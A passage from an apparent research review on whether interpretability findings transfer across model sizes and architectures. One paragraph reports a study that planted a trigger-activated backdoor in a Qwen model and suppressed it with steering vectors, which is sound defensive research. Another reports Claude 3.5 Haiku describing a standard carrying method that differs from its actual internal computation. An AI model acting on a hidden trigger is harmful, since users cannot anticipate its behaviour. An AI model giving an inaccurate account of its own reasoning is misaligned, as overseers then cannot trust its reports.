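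An ablation that spares heads scoring high on both measures may also understate the role of induction. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps a network learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. If so, induction could be essential during training even if the finished model barely needs it, and ablating the finished model wouldn't reveal this.

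How a model is built, as well as its size, can change the balance between induction heads and function-vector heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares three models built to the same 36-layer depth and trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was ordinary, one began with four layers and grew by duplicating blocks of them, and one ran a block of eight layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for learning from examples, as Yin and Steinhardt would predict. But ablating larger shares of the induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from just two heads in the original four layers.

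### Circuits for particular tasks

Induction heads are useful for almost any text. A circuit for one narrow task is a harder test of whether findings hold in larger models, because several heads have to recur and work together in the same way.

Tigges and colleagues looked for such circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, at checkpoints throughout training. They used the two-name task and three others simple enough for small models: matching a pronoun to a name, matching a verb to its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. At each checkpoint, they used a program to search for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

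For the two-name task, researchers divided the algorithm into three steps, which were detecting the repeated name, steering attention away from it, and writing the answer. At each step they ablated the heads thought to be responsible and compared the damage with that from ablating every component that could affect the step. Those heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for more than 70% at the last step. These shares stayed steady during training even as individual heads swapped roles. They were also high in all the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. The 70-million-weight model never learned the task.

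The method therefore carried over well, though some of its parts differed. The circuit in the 160-million-weight model has no duplicate-token heads and depends on induction heads to detect the repetition, while the larger models use both. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. A list of heads from a small model will probably be too short for a large one, even if the description of the steps is right.

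Pythia is a favourable case because its models share their training data and nearly all of their design. Tigges and colleagues warn that tasks too hard for small models might allow more varied algorithms.

### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-weight model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied one of those harder tasks in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. The task was to answer multiple-choice questions by giving the right letter. They measured three sizes of Chinchilla on the MMLU exam, scoring each model by the letter it preferred and then by the answer text it preferred:

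| Weights | Correct by letter | Correct by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The middle-sized model clearly beat guessing only when scored on the text of the answers. It could identify some correct answers but couldn't match them to their letters, so neither smaller model had a circuit to compare with the large model's. The study tests whether the methods scale to larger models, not whether a particular finding holds in them.

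The methods scaled to Chinchilla, which has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers. The researchers found 32 heads and 13 MLP layers that accounted for 80% of the total direct contribution to predicting the right letter. Copying the activations of those 45 components from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance. The components included "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it. Other heads supply the information about which answer is right.

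Explaining how the correct letter heads choose a letter was harder. The researchers compressed each head's queries and keys to three dimensions without loss of performance, and guessed that these dimensions encode an item's place in a list, such as "third". When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task poorly and these heads did not seem to contribute. Their explanation therefore held only partly for letters other than the usual four.

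Choosing the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question no longer requires a large model. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, a Qwen model with half a billion weights did this perfectly on simple questions. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the task had required a large model because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, not because the task was inherently difficult. Researchers could now work out the mechanism in a small model and then look for it in a large one.

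### Predicting a large model's circuit from a small one's

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict which parts of a larger model matter for a task from the parts that matter in a smaller one. Their method has three steps:

1. Score every attention head and MLP layer in the small model by its importance for a task.
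2. Multiply the list of scores by a grid of adjustable weights to get a predicted score for every component of the large model.
3. Run the large model on an altered prompt, restoring each component's original activation in proportion to its predicted score. Adjust the grid until the model gives its original output with as few components restored as possible.

A researcher can train the grid on some tasks and then use it to predict the circuit for another. They judged each circuit by how much of the model's performance it preserved, averaged over circuits of different sizes. The results for simple multiple-choice questions were as follows, where "direct search" means looking for the circuit in the large model itself:

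| Small → large model | Random grid | Predicted circuit | Direct search | Predicted ÷ direct | Same, after subtracting random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 → 3 billion | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1 → 8 billion | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3 → 8 billion | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 → 1.5 billion | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
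| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 → 3 billion | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 → 3 billion | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

Shao and colleagues report the ratio in the second-to-last column. This ratio makes the method look better than it is, because even a random grid scores about 0.25. The last column gives the ratio after subtracting the random score from both numbers. By that measure, prediction nearly failed for Qwen, even between models of 1.5 and 3 billion weights.

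The 103% for the first pair is also less impressive than it looks, because it is measured against direct search, which did badly on the 3-billion model. The predicted circuit scored about the same in that model as in the 8-billion one. On the two-name task in the 3-billion model, direct search scored 0.28 and the best prediction 0.35, neither far above random.

In one of their controls, a grid that matched layers at the same relative depth did no better than a random one, so knowing that a head sits two-thirds of the way up a small model is little help in finding a similar head in a larger one. The trained grid did better, but researchers need full access to the larger model to train it. The method can therefore save work on open-weight models, but outsiders can't use it to predict the circuits of a closed one.

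### Addition in language models

The one-layer networks that learned clock arithmetic were trained only on sums. Language models are trained on text in which numbers appear in prices, dates and page references, so they could have learned to add quite differently.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found circles in them too. They studied GPT-J, the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. All three represent a number *a* approximately as a combination of nine quantities:

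*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity places the number along a line, and each pair places it on a circle where positions repeat every *T* numbers. Together they form a kind of helix. On the circle for *T* = 10, the numbers 6, 36 and 96 share a position because they end in the same digit. Nothing favored particular frequencies in the one-layer networks, but these periods fit the way people write numbers.

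Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by patching in the nine-part approximation instead of the real activation. This raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for the nine directions in which the activations vary most. So the helix captures most of what the model needs for addition. The approximation did worse than those nine directions for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so the representation of numbers probably has other parts.

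The claim that the models add by the clock method has weaker support. In GPT-J, attention heads move the two numbers' helices to the end of the prompt, MLP layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a helix for the sum in the other two models, and took this as strong evidence that those models use the clock method too. But more than one calculation could produce that helix. The dispute over clocks and pizzas in one-layer networks arose for the same reason.

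Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already proposed a different account of two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia, and of Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion weights. They argued that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each follow a simple rule, rather than with a single algorithm. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and 158 ends up highest because many of them raise its score. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to answer correctly, and 91% of the most important neurons fitted at least one rule. The criterion was fairly loose, since a neuron could qualify if about 60% of the prompts matched.

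The two accounts may be more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even answers could be using the circle for *T* = 2, and one that responds to answers between 150 and 180 could be using the line or the largest circle. The helix would then describe how the models represent numbers, and the rules would describe what individual neurons do with that representation. The remaining disagreement is about whether the neurons together amount to an algorithm.

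In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar division of labour in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the answer and another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that it must end in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the 1.

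Periodic representations of numbers therefore carried over from one-layer networks to language models thousands of times larger, and they matter a great deal for addition. There was much less reason to expect the exact procedure to carry over as well.

### Superposition

Researchers first found superposition in networks they had designed to show it. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. When the features often occurred together, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions, for instance by arranging five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. These experiments showed that networks can use superposition and when it helps, but not how much language models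 use it.

Sparse autoencoders seemed to extend the idea of superposition to full-sized models. Barez and colleagues date the use of these autoencoders on models with billions of weights to mid-2024. Anthropic researchers trained dictionaries of up to 34 million items on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. One item was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the researchers increased that item's activation, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers, so the item's direction clearly affects what the model does. The number of items is weaker evidence for superposition, because the researchers choose the size of the dictionary.

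Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had earlier studied InceptionV1's curve detectors, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most individual neurons are understandable, which would be unexpected if features share neurons. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In November, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

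Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately affects the result, because a neuron that represents one thing when positive and another when negative then counts as two interpretable units instead of one confusing one. In the 2022 test of SoLU networks, only about 35% of the neurons in ordinary transformers counted as interpretable. The two figures come from different networks and counting methods, so they don't show that newer models are more interpretable.

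The new results concern neurons, so they also leave open whether superposition occurs elsewhere. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries describe the residual stream, which connects the model's layers and isn't made of neurons. A model could have mostly readable neurons and still pack many features into that stream. But the inference from toy networks that a language model's neurons are mostly uninterpretable mixtures now looks doubtful.

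### Steering directions

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour. To make a model refuse more often, for example, they can take its average activation on requests it refuses, subtract its average on requests it accepts, and add the difference to its activations as it generates text. If such a vector also worked in a larger model, researchers could develop it in a small one with less compute.

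The activations of two models usually have different lengths and no shared coordinates, so the vector needs translating. One approach uses the lists of numbers into which each model turns its tokens. Researchers look for the matrix *A* that minimises

the sum over many tokens of |*A* × (token in small model) − (token in large model)|²

and then multiply the steering vector by *A*.

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) summarises two studies that moved steering vectors from smaller models to larger ones. Lee and colleagues fitted a matrix on 100,000 tokens to convert vectors from one model for use in another. Seven vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 or 3 billion parameters had much the same effect in the 8-billion-parameter model as vectors made for that model. In the other study, a vector against toxic language, moved from GPT-2 large to GPT-2 XL, reduced toxicity by 20–25%.

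Oozeer and colleagues started with a Qwen model of half a billion weights that had a backdoor, a planted bad behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. They used a small network to translate a vector that suppressed the behaviour for use in a larger Qwen model and a Llama model with 3 billion weights. The trigger's success rate in those two models fell from nearly 100% to under 5%, within two percentage points of the rate achieved with vectors made for them.

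These figures call for some caution because Upadhyay and colleagues, who include Oozeer, are arguing for a law that would make AI companies release small versions of their largest models. They also credit a 2023 Anthropic study with finding shared features in models with 70 million and a billion weights, although that study examined a one-layer transformer.

Even if the figures are right, they support a narrower claim than the one about circuits. A translated vector that works shows that both models have a usable direction for a behaviour such as refusal, but the components that produce and use that direction could still differ. A working vector may be enough for someone who only wants to change the larger model's behaviour and has access to its activations. The largest model in these transfers had 8 billion weights, far fewer than the frontier models the proposed law is meant for.

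## How changes in architecture make older networks unrepresentative

Most tests of whether findings hold in larger models compared networks of similar design. Meanwhile, developers have changed nearly every part of the transformer. Raschka finds recent models surprisingly similar to GPT-2 in overall structure and calls many of the changes minor refinements. But even a minor refinement can break an interpretability method that relied on the old design.

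OpenAI's own models make a convenient comparison. The gpt-oss models of August 2025 were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, as Raschka points out in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the design of the smaller one:

| Part | GPT-2 small | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 124 million | 20.9 billion, with 3.6 billion used per token |
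| Size | 12 layers, stream of 768 numbers | 24 layers, stream of 2,880 numbers |
| Positions | learned, added to the stream | rotary, applied inside each head |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
| MLP neurons | GELU | gated (SwiGLU) |
| Heads per layer | 12, each with its own keys and values | 64, sharing 8 sets of keys and values |
| MLPs per layer | 1 | 32 experts, with 4 used per token |
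| Reach of attention | all earlier tokens | the last 128 tokens in half of the layers, all earlier tokens in the rest |
| Attention shares | add up to 1 | can add up to less than 1 |

### What each change does to the methods

GPT-2 has a learned list of numbers for each position in the text and adds it to the residual stream at the start. Rotary models instead rotate each head's queries and keys by an angle that grows with their position, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are:

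score = query × rotation(distance) × key

Some heads in GPT-2 continue a repeated phrase by copying position information from the residual stream. Heads in a model with rotary position embeddings can't do this, because the model doesn't add positions to the stream. Rotary embeddings also complicate the analysis of a head's QK matrix, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods, defines as the product of the head's query and key matrices. With rotary embeddings, this product is different for each distance between tokens.

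The change from LayerNorm to RMSNorm matters less. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, but it still divides the residual stream by its overall size, so it has the same rescaling problem that led researchers to remove LayerNorm from GPT-2.

A gated MLP changes what a neuron is. A GPT-2 neuron computes one weighted sum and passes it through GELU, a smooth function that turns most negative sums into roughly zero. A standard gated neuron computes two weighted sums and multiplies them:

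output = SiLU(first sum) × second sum

A gated neuron applies SiLU, a function shaped much like GELU, to one weighted sum of its inputs and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. If the first sum is 3 and the second is −2, the output is about −5.7, whereas a GELU neuron's output never falls below about −0.2. A researcher who labels a gated neuron from the texts that activate it most strongly also has to look at the texts that make it most negative, because the two groups may have nothing in common.

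Attention heads that share keys and values are less independent. In gpt-oss-20b, eight query heads share each set. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) explains that each still has its own query and output matrices, so the eight can attend to different words and write different things to the residual stream. But ablating a shared set of values disables all eight. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) argues that sharing greatly simplifies the analysis, since there are fewer keys and values to examine.

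In a mixture of experts, many smaller MLPs replace the single MLP in each layer, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In gpt-oss-20b, the experts hold about 91% of the weights. The router in each layer chooses 4 of 32 experts, which allows 35,960 combinations, so an account of what "the MLP" does may hold for only some tokens. Barez and colleagues point out that activation patching in one layer can also change which experts later layers select, so the result mixes the effect of the patched information with the effect of using different weights. Researchers could separate the two effects by running the patch twice, once with the original choice of experts held fixed and once with the routers choosing again.

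Limited attention windows restrict which layers can contain a mechanism. The 14-token sentence about Mary and John fits inside a window of 128 tokens, so the heads that process it could be in any layer of gpt-oss. An induction head that continues a phrase from 500 tokens earlier must be in a layer with full attention.

Recent models can differ from one another as well as from GPT-2 small, so a finding in gpt-oss may not hold for the others. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) compares gpt-oss with two models of similar size. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses full attention in every layer and routes each token to 8 of 128 experts. Gemma 4 26B has five layers with a 1,024-token attention window for every layer with full attention, and it has one expert that is always active.

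### Designs that alter the residual stream

The changes from GPT-2 to gpt-oss leave the residual stream alone. Some models from 2026 do not. DeepSeek (2026) built its V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion weights, with several parallel streams:

new streams = *B* × streams + *C* × layer(*A* × streams)

*A* combines the streams into one input for the layer, *C* distributes the layer's output among them, and *B* mixes the streams with one another. The model recomputes all three from its current activations.

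DeepSeek requires each row and column of *B* to add up to 1, so mixing moves information between streams without changing their total. For example, it might turn values of 4 and 0 in two streams into 3 and 1. The total is therefore still a running sum of what the layers have written, scaled by *C*. But each layer works on its own blend of the streams, so a researcher can't tell from the total alone what a layer received.

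Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained and released a four-stream model with 781 million weights for *Ablate and Rescue*, because no pretrained four-stream model was publicly available. They note that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. To compare the streams, they set two of them to zero at one layer, restored one of the two, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this undid. When they zeroed streams 0 and 2, restoring stream 0 undid 81% of the damage and restoring stream 2 undid 75%, so each could largely replace the other. Streams 1 and 3 had similar activations, but restoring stream 3 undid 82% and restoring stream 1 only 67%, a difference that a researcher who relied on similarity would have missed.

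Peng and colleagues kept the mixing weights fixed during these tests, so the results leave out any effect of the ablation on mixing. Their model was also weak. It passed their check for knowing a fact on only 65 of 21,919 examples, so they measured changes in its predictions instead of its accuracy.

DeepSeek also changed what attention acts on. In V4, a head attends to compressed entries that each summarise several tokens, plus a small window of recent tokens in full. A claim such as "the head attends to the first 'John'" can therefore be true only of nearby text. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the upper 20 of the 40 layers take their long-range keys and values from the output of the lower 20, and most of the prompt's tokens skip the full computation in the upper half. This conflicts with the usual patching sweep over every layer and position, which assumes that the model computes something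 at each of them.

### Whether shared heads concentrate circuits

Changes in architecture might also make newer networks easier to study. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, makes this case by comparing three Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, in which heads share them. Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, most important first, and counted how many it took to cause 80% of the possible damage. At about 1.5 billion weights, the results were:

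| Task | Pythia 1.4B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Query heads that Qwen2.5 could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts that all models in the family know | 50 | 1 | 6 |
| Continuing repeated random tokens | 22 | 6 | up to 36 |
| Two-name sentences | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Venkatesh concludes that shared keys and values concentrate circuits into a few heads, and that large deployed models may therefore be easier to analyse than researchers assume.

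The last column gives a reason for doubt, because six query heads share each set of keys and values in this Qwen2.5 model, and ablating one set disables all six. If we count query heads, Qwen2.5 might lose more than Pythia before failing on two of the three tasks, and only the gap for facts remains large.

That gap has other possible causes. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The prompts also differed, since Pythia completed sentences and Qwen2.5 answered questions, as did the sets of shared facts, with 84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5. The choice of facts can greatly affect the result. The largest Pythia model needed 93 ablations on the shared facts but only 4 on the full set of facts it could recall.

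The damage in Qwen2.5 may also be too general to reveal a circuit for facts. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical heads for both facts and names were in the first layer, layer 0. Every later layer depends on its output, so disabling part of it could disrupt almost any task. Venkatesh found that ablating other layers did not cause such damage, which shows that layer 0 matters more than they do, but not that it stores or retrieves facts. Measuring how much the same ablation worsens predictions on ordinary text would help test whether the damage is general. The damage to the 1.5-billion-weight model looks more specific on the two-name sentences. Its logit difference went from 1.37 to −1.03, so it came to prefer the wrong name instead of merely losing its preference.

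The smallest Qwen2.5 model in the study also shares keys and values, but ablating all of layer 0 lowered its accuracy on facts by only 36%, compared with 97% and 93% in the larger two. Sharing is therefore not enough to produce the bottleneck. To test whether it contributes, someone would have to train two models that differ only in whether their heads share keys and values, as Venkatesh recommends.

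### Readability in newer image networks

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) with eight other networks to check whether progress in image networks had made them easier to understand. The largest had 13 times as many weights as GoogLeNet, and two had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

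Zimmermann and colleagues showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit (roughly, a neuron) and nine that activated it least, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. They were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing, and no network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Participants did slightly worse on the two newest designs.

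The 80% came from an easy version of the test, in which the two new images were near the extremes of the unit's response. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers chose less extreme images. They also tried computer-generated reference images. Other researchers had developed and tuned that technique mainly on GoogLeNet, so the comparison could favour GoogLeNet even after the adjustments made for this study. The result with photographs doesn't have this problem.

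The study tested single units, a method that can miss features that sparse autoencoders find, such as InceptionV1's extra curve detectors. A newer network could have clear features spread over many units. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues still described large studies of features and circuits in modern convolutional networks as limited. The 2023 result is therefore good evidence that scale alone did not make units more readable, but it doesn't show whether findings from InceptionV1 hold in its successors.

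### Attention sinks and very large activations

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Sinks seem to arise because a head's attention shares must add up to 1. Even when no token is useful to the head, its attention must go somewhere, and the first token is a harmless place for it. In the ordinary model trained for *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the first token received 46.7% of all attention.

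The first token in a sequence often has a few enormous activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that in seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produces them when placed first. An early MLP layer adds them to the residual stream, they persist through the middle layers, and a late layer cancels them. They dominate the stream after RMSNorm divides it by its size, so attention heads receive nearly the same input from the first token whatever word it is. This makes it easy for heads to learn to attend to that token by default.

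Sinks and huge activations occur together in so many models that they could pass for one general property of transformers. Sun and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-weight models from scratch, changing one part of the design at a time:

| Design | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| GELU instead of gated neurons | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 |
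| A bounded function instead of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 |

All four models predicted text about equally well. Changing the normalisation removed most of the huge activations but left the attention sinks, so the sinks don't depend on those activations.

*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) reports that clamping three of the huge activations in Llama 3 8B abolished its sink. This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' finding that a network trained without such activations produces a sink by other means, because Li clamped them in a network that had already learned to use them. Li also reports that GPT-2 small and Pythia produce their sinks differently from Llama.

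Other designs remove the sinks themselves. Qiu and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. A head with nothing to contribute can now close its gate, and the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gated models also performed better, which gives developers a reason to adopt the design. In gpt-oss, OpenAI instead added a learned term *b* to the formula for attention shares:

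share of token *i* = exp(score of *i*) / (exp(*b*) + sum of exp(score) over all tokens)

If four tokens each score 0 and *b* is 3, they receive about 17% of the attention between them and the rest goes nowhere.

Gates reduce the huge activations too. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compares Pythia models of 410 million weights and reports a largest activation of 378 with a gate and 17,536 without one. A small pilot, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), replaced the residual stream's running sum with a weighted selection of earlier outputs. The largest activations fell by 60%, but the attention sinks did not shrink.

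These differences affect how researchers identify heads. Li found that on ordinary text, three induction heads in GPT-2 small put 79–97% of their attention on the first token because they had nothing to continue. Someone who searched a gated model for heads that attend this heavily to the first token could miss induction heads that do the same job.

### Networks without attention heads

Mamba and RWKV are language models that replace standard attention with a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary that the network updates at every token. In simplified form,

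new state = *a* × old state + contribution of the current token

where *a* controls how much the network retains. If *a* were always 0.9, only about 35% of a token's contribution would remain ten tokens later. In Mamba, *a* depends on the input, so the network can hold on to a name and forget filler words.

A recurrent network can still solve the two-name task, but it can't do so with a name-mover head that looks back at "Mary". The name has to survive in the state until the end of the sentence. Researchers can patch the state much as they patch a residual stream, but they lose a convenient source of hypotheses. As Singh (2026) explains in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, researchers can inspect attention shares directly, whereas in recurrent models the dynamics of the state determine how tokens affect one another. (Even in transformers, a head's attention pattern doesn't establish what it does.)

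Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted several transformer methods, including steering vectors, editing stored facts and testing circuits, to such networks "with varying success". This is better evidence that methods carry over than that particular circuits do. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question which findings about transformers hold for neural networks in general.

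### Reasoning training

Training can make a network less like GPT-2 without any change to its architecture. After gpt-oss learned to predict text, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach it to work through problems in writing before answering. A keyword in the prompt sets how much the model reasons. On the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition, gpt-oss-20b answered 37% of the questions correctly at the low setting and 92% at the high one, with the same weights and no tools.

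Nearly all the circuits researchers have found in GPT-2 small explain how it chooses a single token. But gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning effort set to high, writes an average of more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem. A researcher who traced only the final answer might find little more than attention heads copying a number the model had already written, a circuit that could be correct but wouldn't explain how the model solved the problem.

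### Which findings survive a change of parts

Induction heads have persisted through the most changes in architecture. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) surveys all 208 heads of Gemma 2 2B, which has rotary position embeddings and keys and values shared between heads. Four of the 15 heads that stood out most were induction heads, each in a different layer. The strongest of the four was nearly inactive on ordinary text, as induction heads in GPT-2 small are. Li found the same switch from attending to the first token by default to continuing a repeated phrase in GPT-2 small, Pythia and Llama 3, which handle positions in three different ways.

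The arrangement of the heads is less stable. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a model that compresses keys and values into one short list of numbers per token. Previous-token heads formed in its early layers and induction heads later, as in ordinary transformers, but all five induction heads were in a single layer. One proposed hypothesis is that the shared list makes it efficient for them to form together.

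These studies mostly identify heads by where they attend, so they give better evidence that the behaviour recurs than that the heads matter equally to each model. The evidence that the two-name circuit recurs is weaker still. Qwen2.5 can do the task with shared keys and values, but Venkatesh counted the heads it needs without working out their roles, so the model may not have the name movers and inhibition heads found in GPT-2 small.

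Other findings clearly depend on a particular architectural component. A model can copy positional information out of the residual stream only if its design puts that information there. Strong attention sinks largely disappear when the architecture lets a head contribute nothing, and the largest activations depend heavily on normalisation. Sinks had appeared in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen. Finding something in several model families is therefore weak evidence that it will persist in later architectures if all those families share the component that produces it.

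## Why tracing a feature to its source requires open training data

Architecture limits what a network can learn, but the content of most features comes from the training data. Pythia has features for LaTeX formulas because its training data includes formulas that people wrote in LaTeX. Once researchers find such a feature, they may want to know which training texts produced it.

The weights alone can't answer this. At each training step, the optimiser makes a small change to the weights, in simplified form:

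new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient measures how the loss on the current batch of text would change if each weight rose slightly. Training uses the gradient to update the weights. The final weights are the starting weights plus the sum of these updates, and the individual updates can't be recovered from that sum, just as 12 could be 5 + 7 or 4 + 8. Researchers can run new text through the network to see what activates a feature for pets, but this doesn't show whether the feature came from veterinary manuals, novels or dog food advertisements.

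An open-weight model such as Gemma comes with its final weights, while a fully open model also comes with its training text and, ideally, the order in which the model was trained on it.

### Glitch tokens and a closed corpus

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) described strings that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 models misbehave. One model reliably insulted Watkins. Each string, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", was a single token in the models' vocabulary, and these strings are now known as glitch tokens.

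Rumbelow and Watkins found the glitch tokens by accident. They explain in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023) that they were grouping the lists of numbers that represent the 50,257 tokens, and the tokens nearest the centre of the whole set kept turning up. One might expect to find tokens there that rarely appeared in training, because little would have moved them to a distinctive position.

The likely cause lies in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers build it before they train the model, and it gives frequent strings their own tokens. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes glitch tokens as strings that are in the vocabulary but nearly or entirely absent from the training text. For instance, GPT-4 misread " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL". Simon Willison notes that the string might come from a Reddit user, davidjl123, who had posted 163,477 times in a forum for counting.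 The name could easily have gotten its own token if the tokenizer's training text included the forum, and then almost never appeared in the model's training text.

Outsiders can't confirm this for GPT-2 without WebText, its unpublished training text. Perhaps some of these strings were common in WebText but appeared only in long lists of usernames, from which a network could learn little. Counting the strings would settle the matter, and researchers could do that for GPT-J, which has the same vocabulary and was trained on the Pile, a public collection. They could then check whether the rarest strings cause the most trouble. Pythia was also trained on the Pile, but according to a comment on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, its tokenizer doesn't seem to have such tokens in the same way.

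### Searching for matching text

With an open corpus, the simplest method is to search it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that compares an answer from one of Ai2's OLMo models with all of that model's training data. For the largest OLMo 2 model, this means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
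2. It keeps the most distinctive ones, which are usually long and contain rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten passages containing each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer.

This takes about 4.5 seconds because an index lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For "banana", the order would be a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. All occurrences of "ana" are next to each other, so the program can find them the way a person finds a word in a dictionary.

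Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the model's answer. In one of their examples, an OLMo model solved a competition problem that required the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, and the whole line of working, ending in 210, appears in its training data. The model might have memorised that line, or it might have learned the formula from thousands of other examples and worked out the same result, in which case deleting the matching document would change nothing.

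Exact matching also misses sources that use different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did badly on code passages longer than 15 tokens after their variables were renamed, because every new name breaks the match.

Features are even harder to trace, because a feature isn't a piece of text. A researcher can search the corpus for passages that strongly activate a feature, but these passages show what the trained network responds to and may have played no special part in creating the feature.

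### Counting words that occur together

Another approach is to count how often something appears in the corpus and compare the count with what researchers find in the network. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, did this for facts such as the instrument a musician plays. For some kinds of fact, a single formula approximates what many layers of the network do:

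representation of "trumpet" ≈ *W* × representation of "Miles Davis" + *b*

The same *W* and *b* also turn "Cat Stevens" into "guitar". For other kinds of fact, no such formula works well, and nobody knew why.

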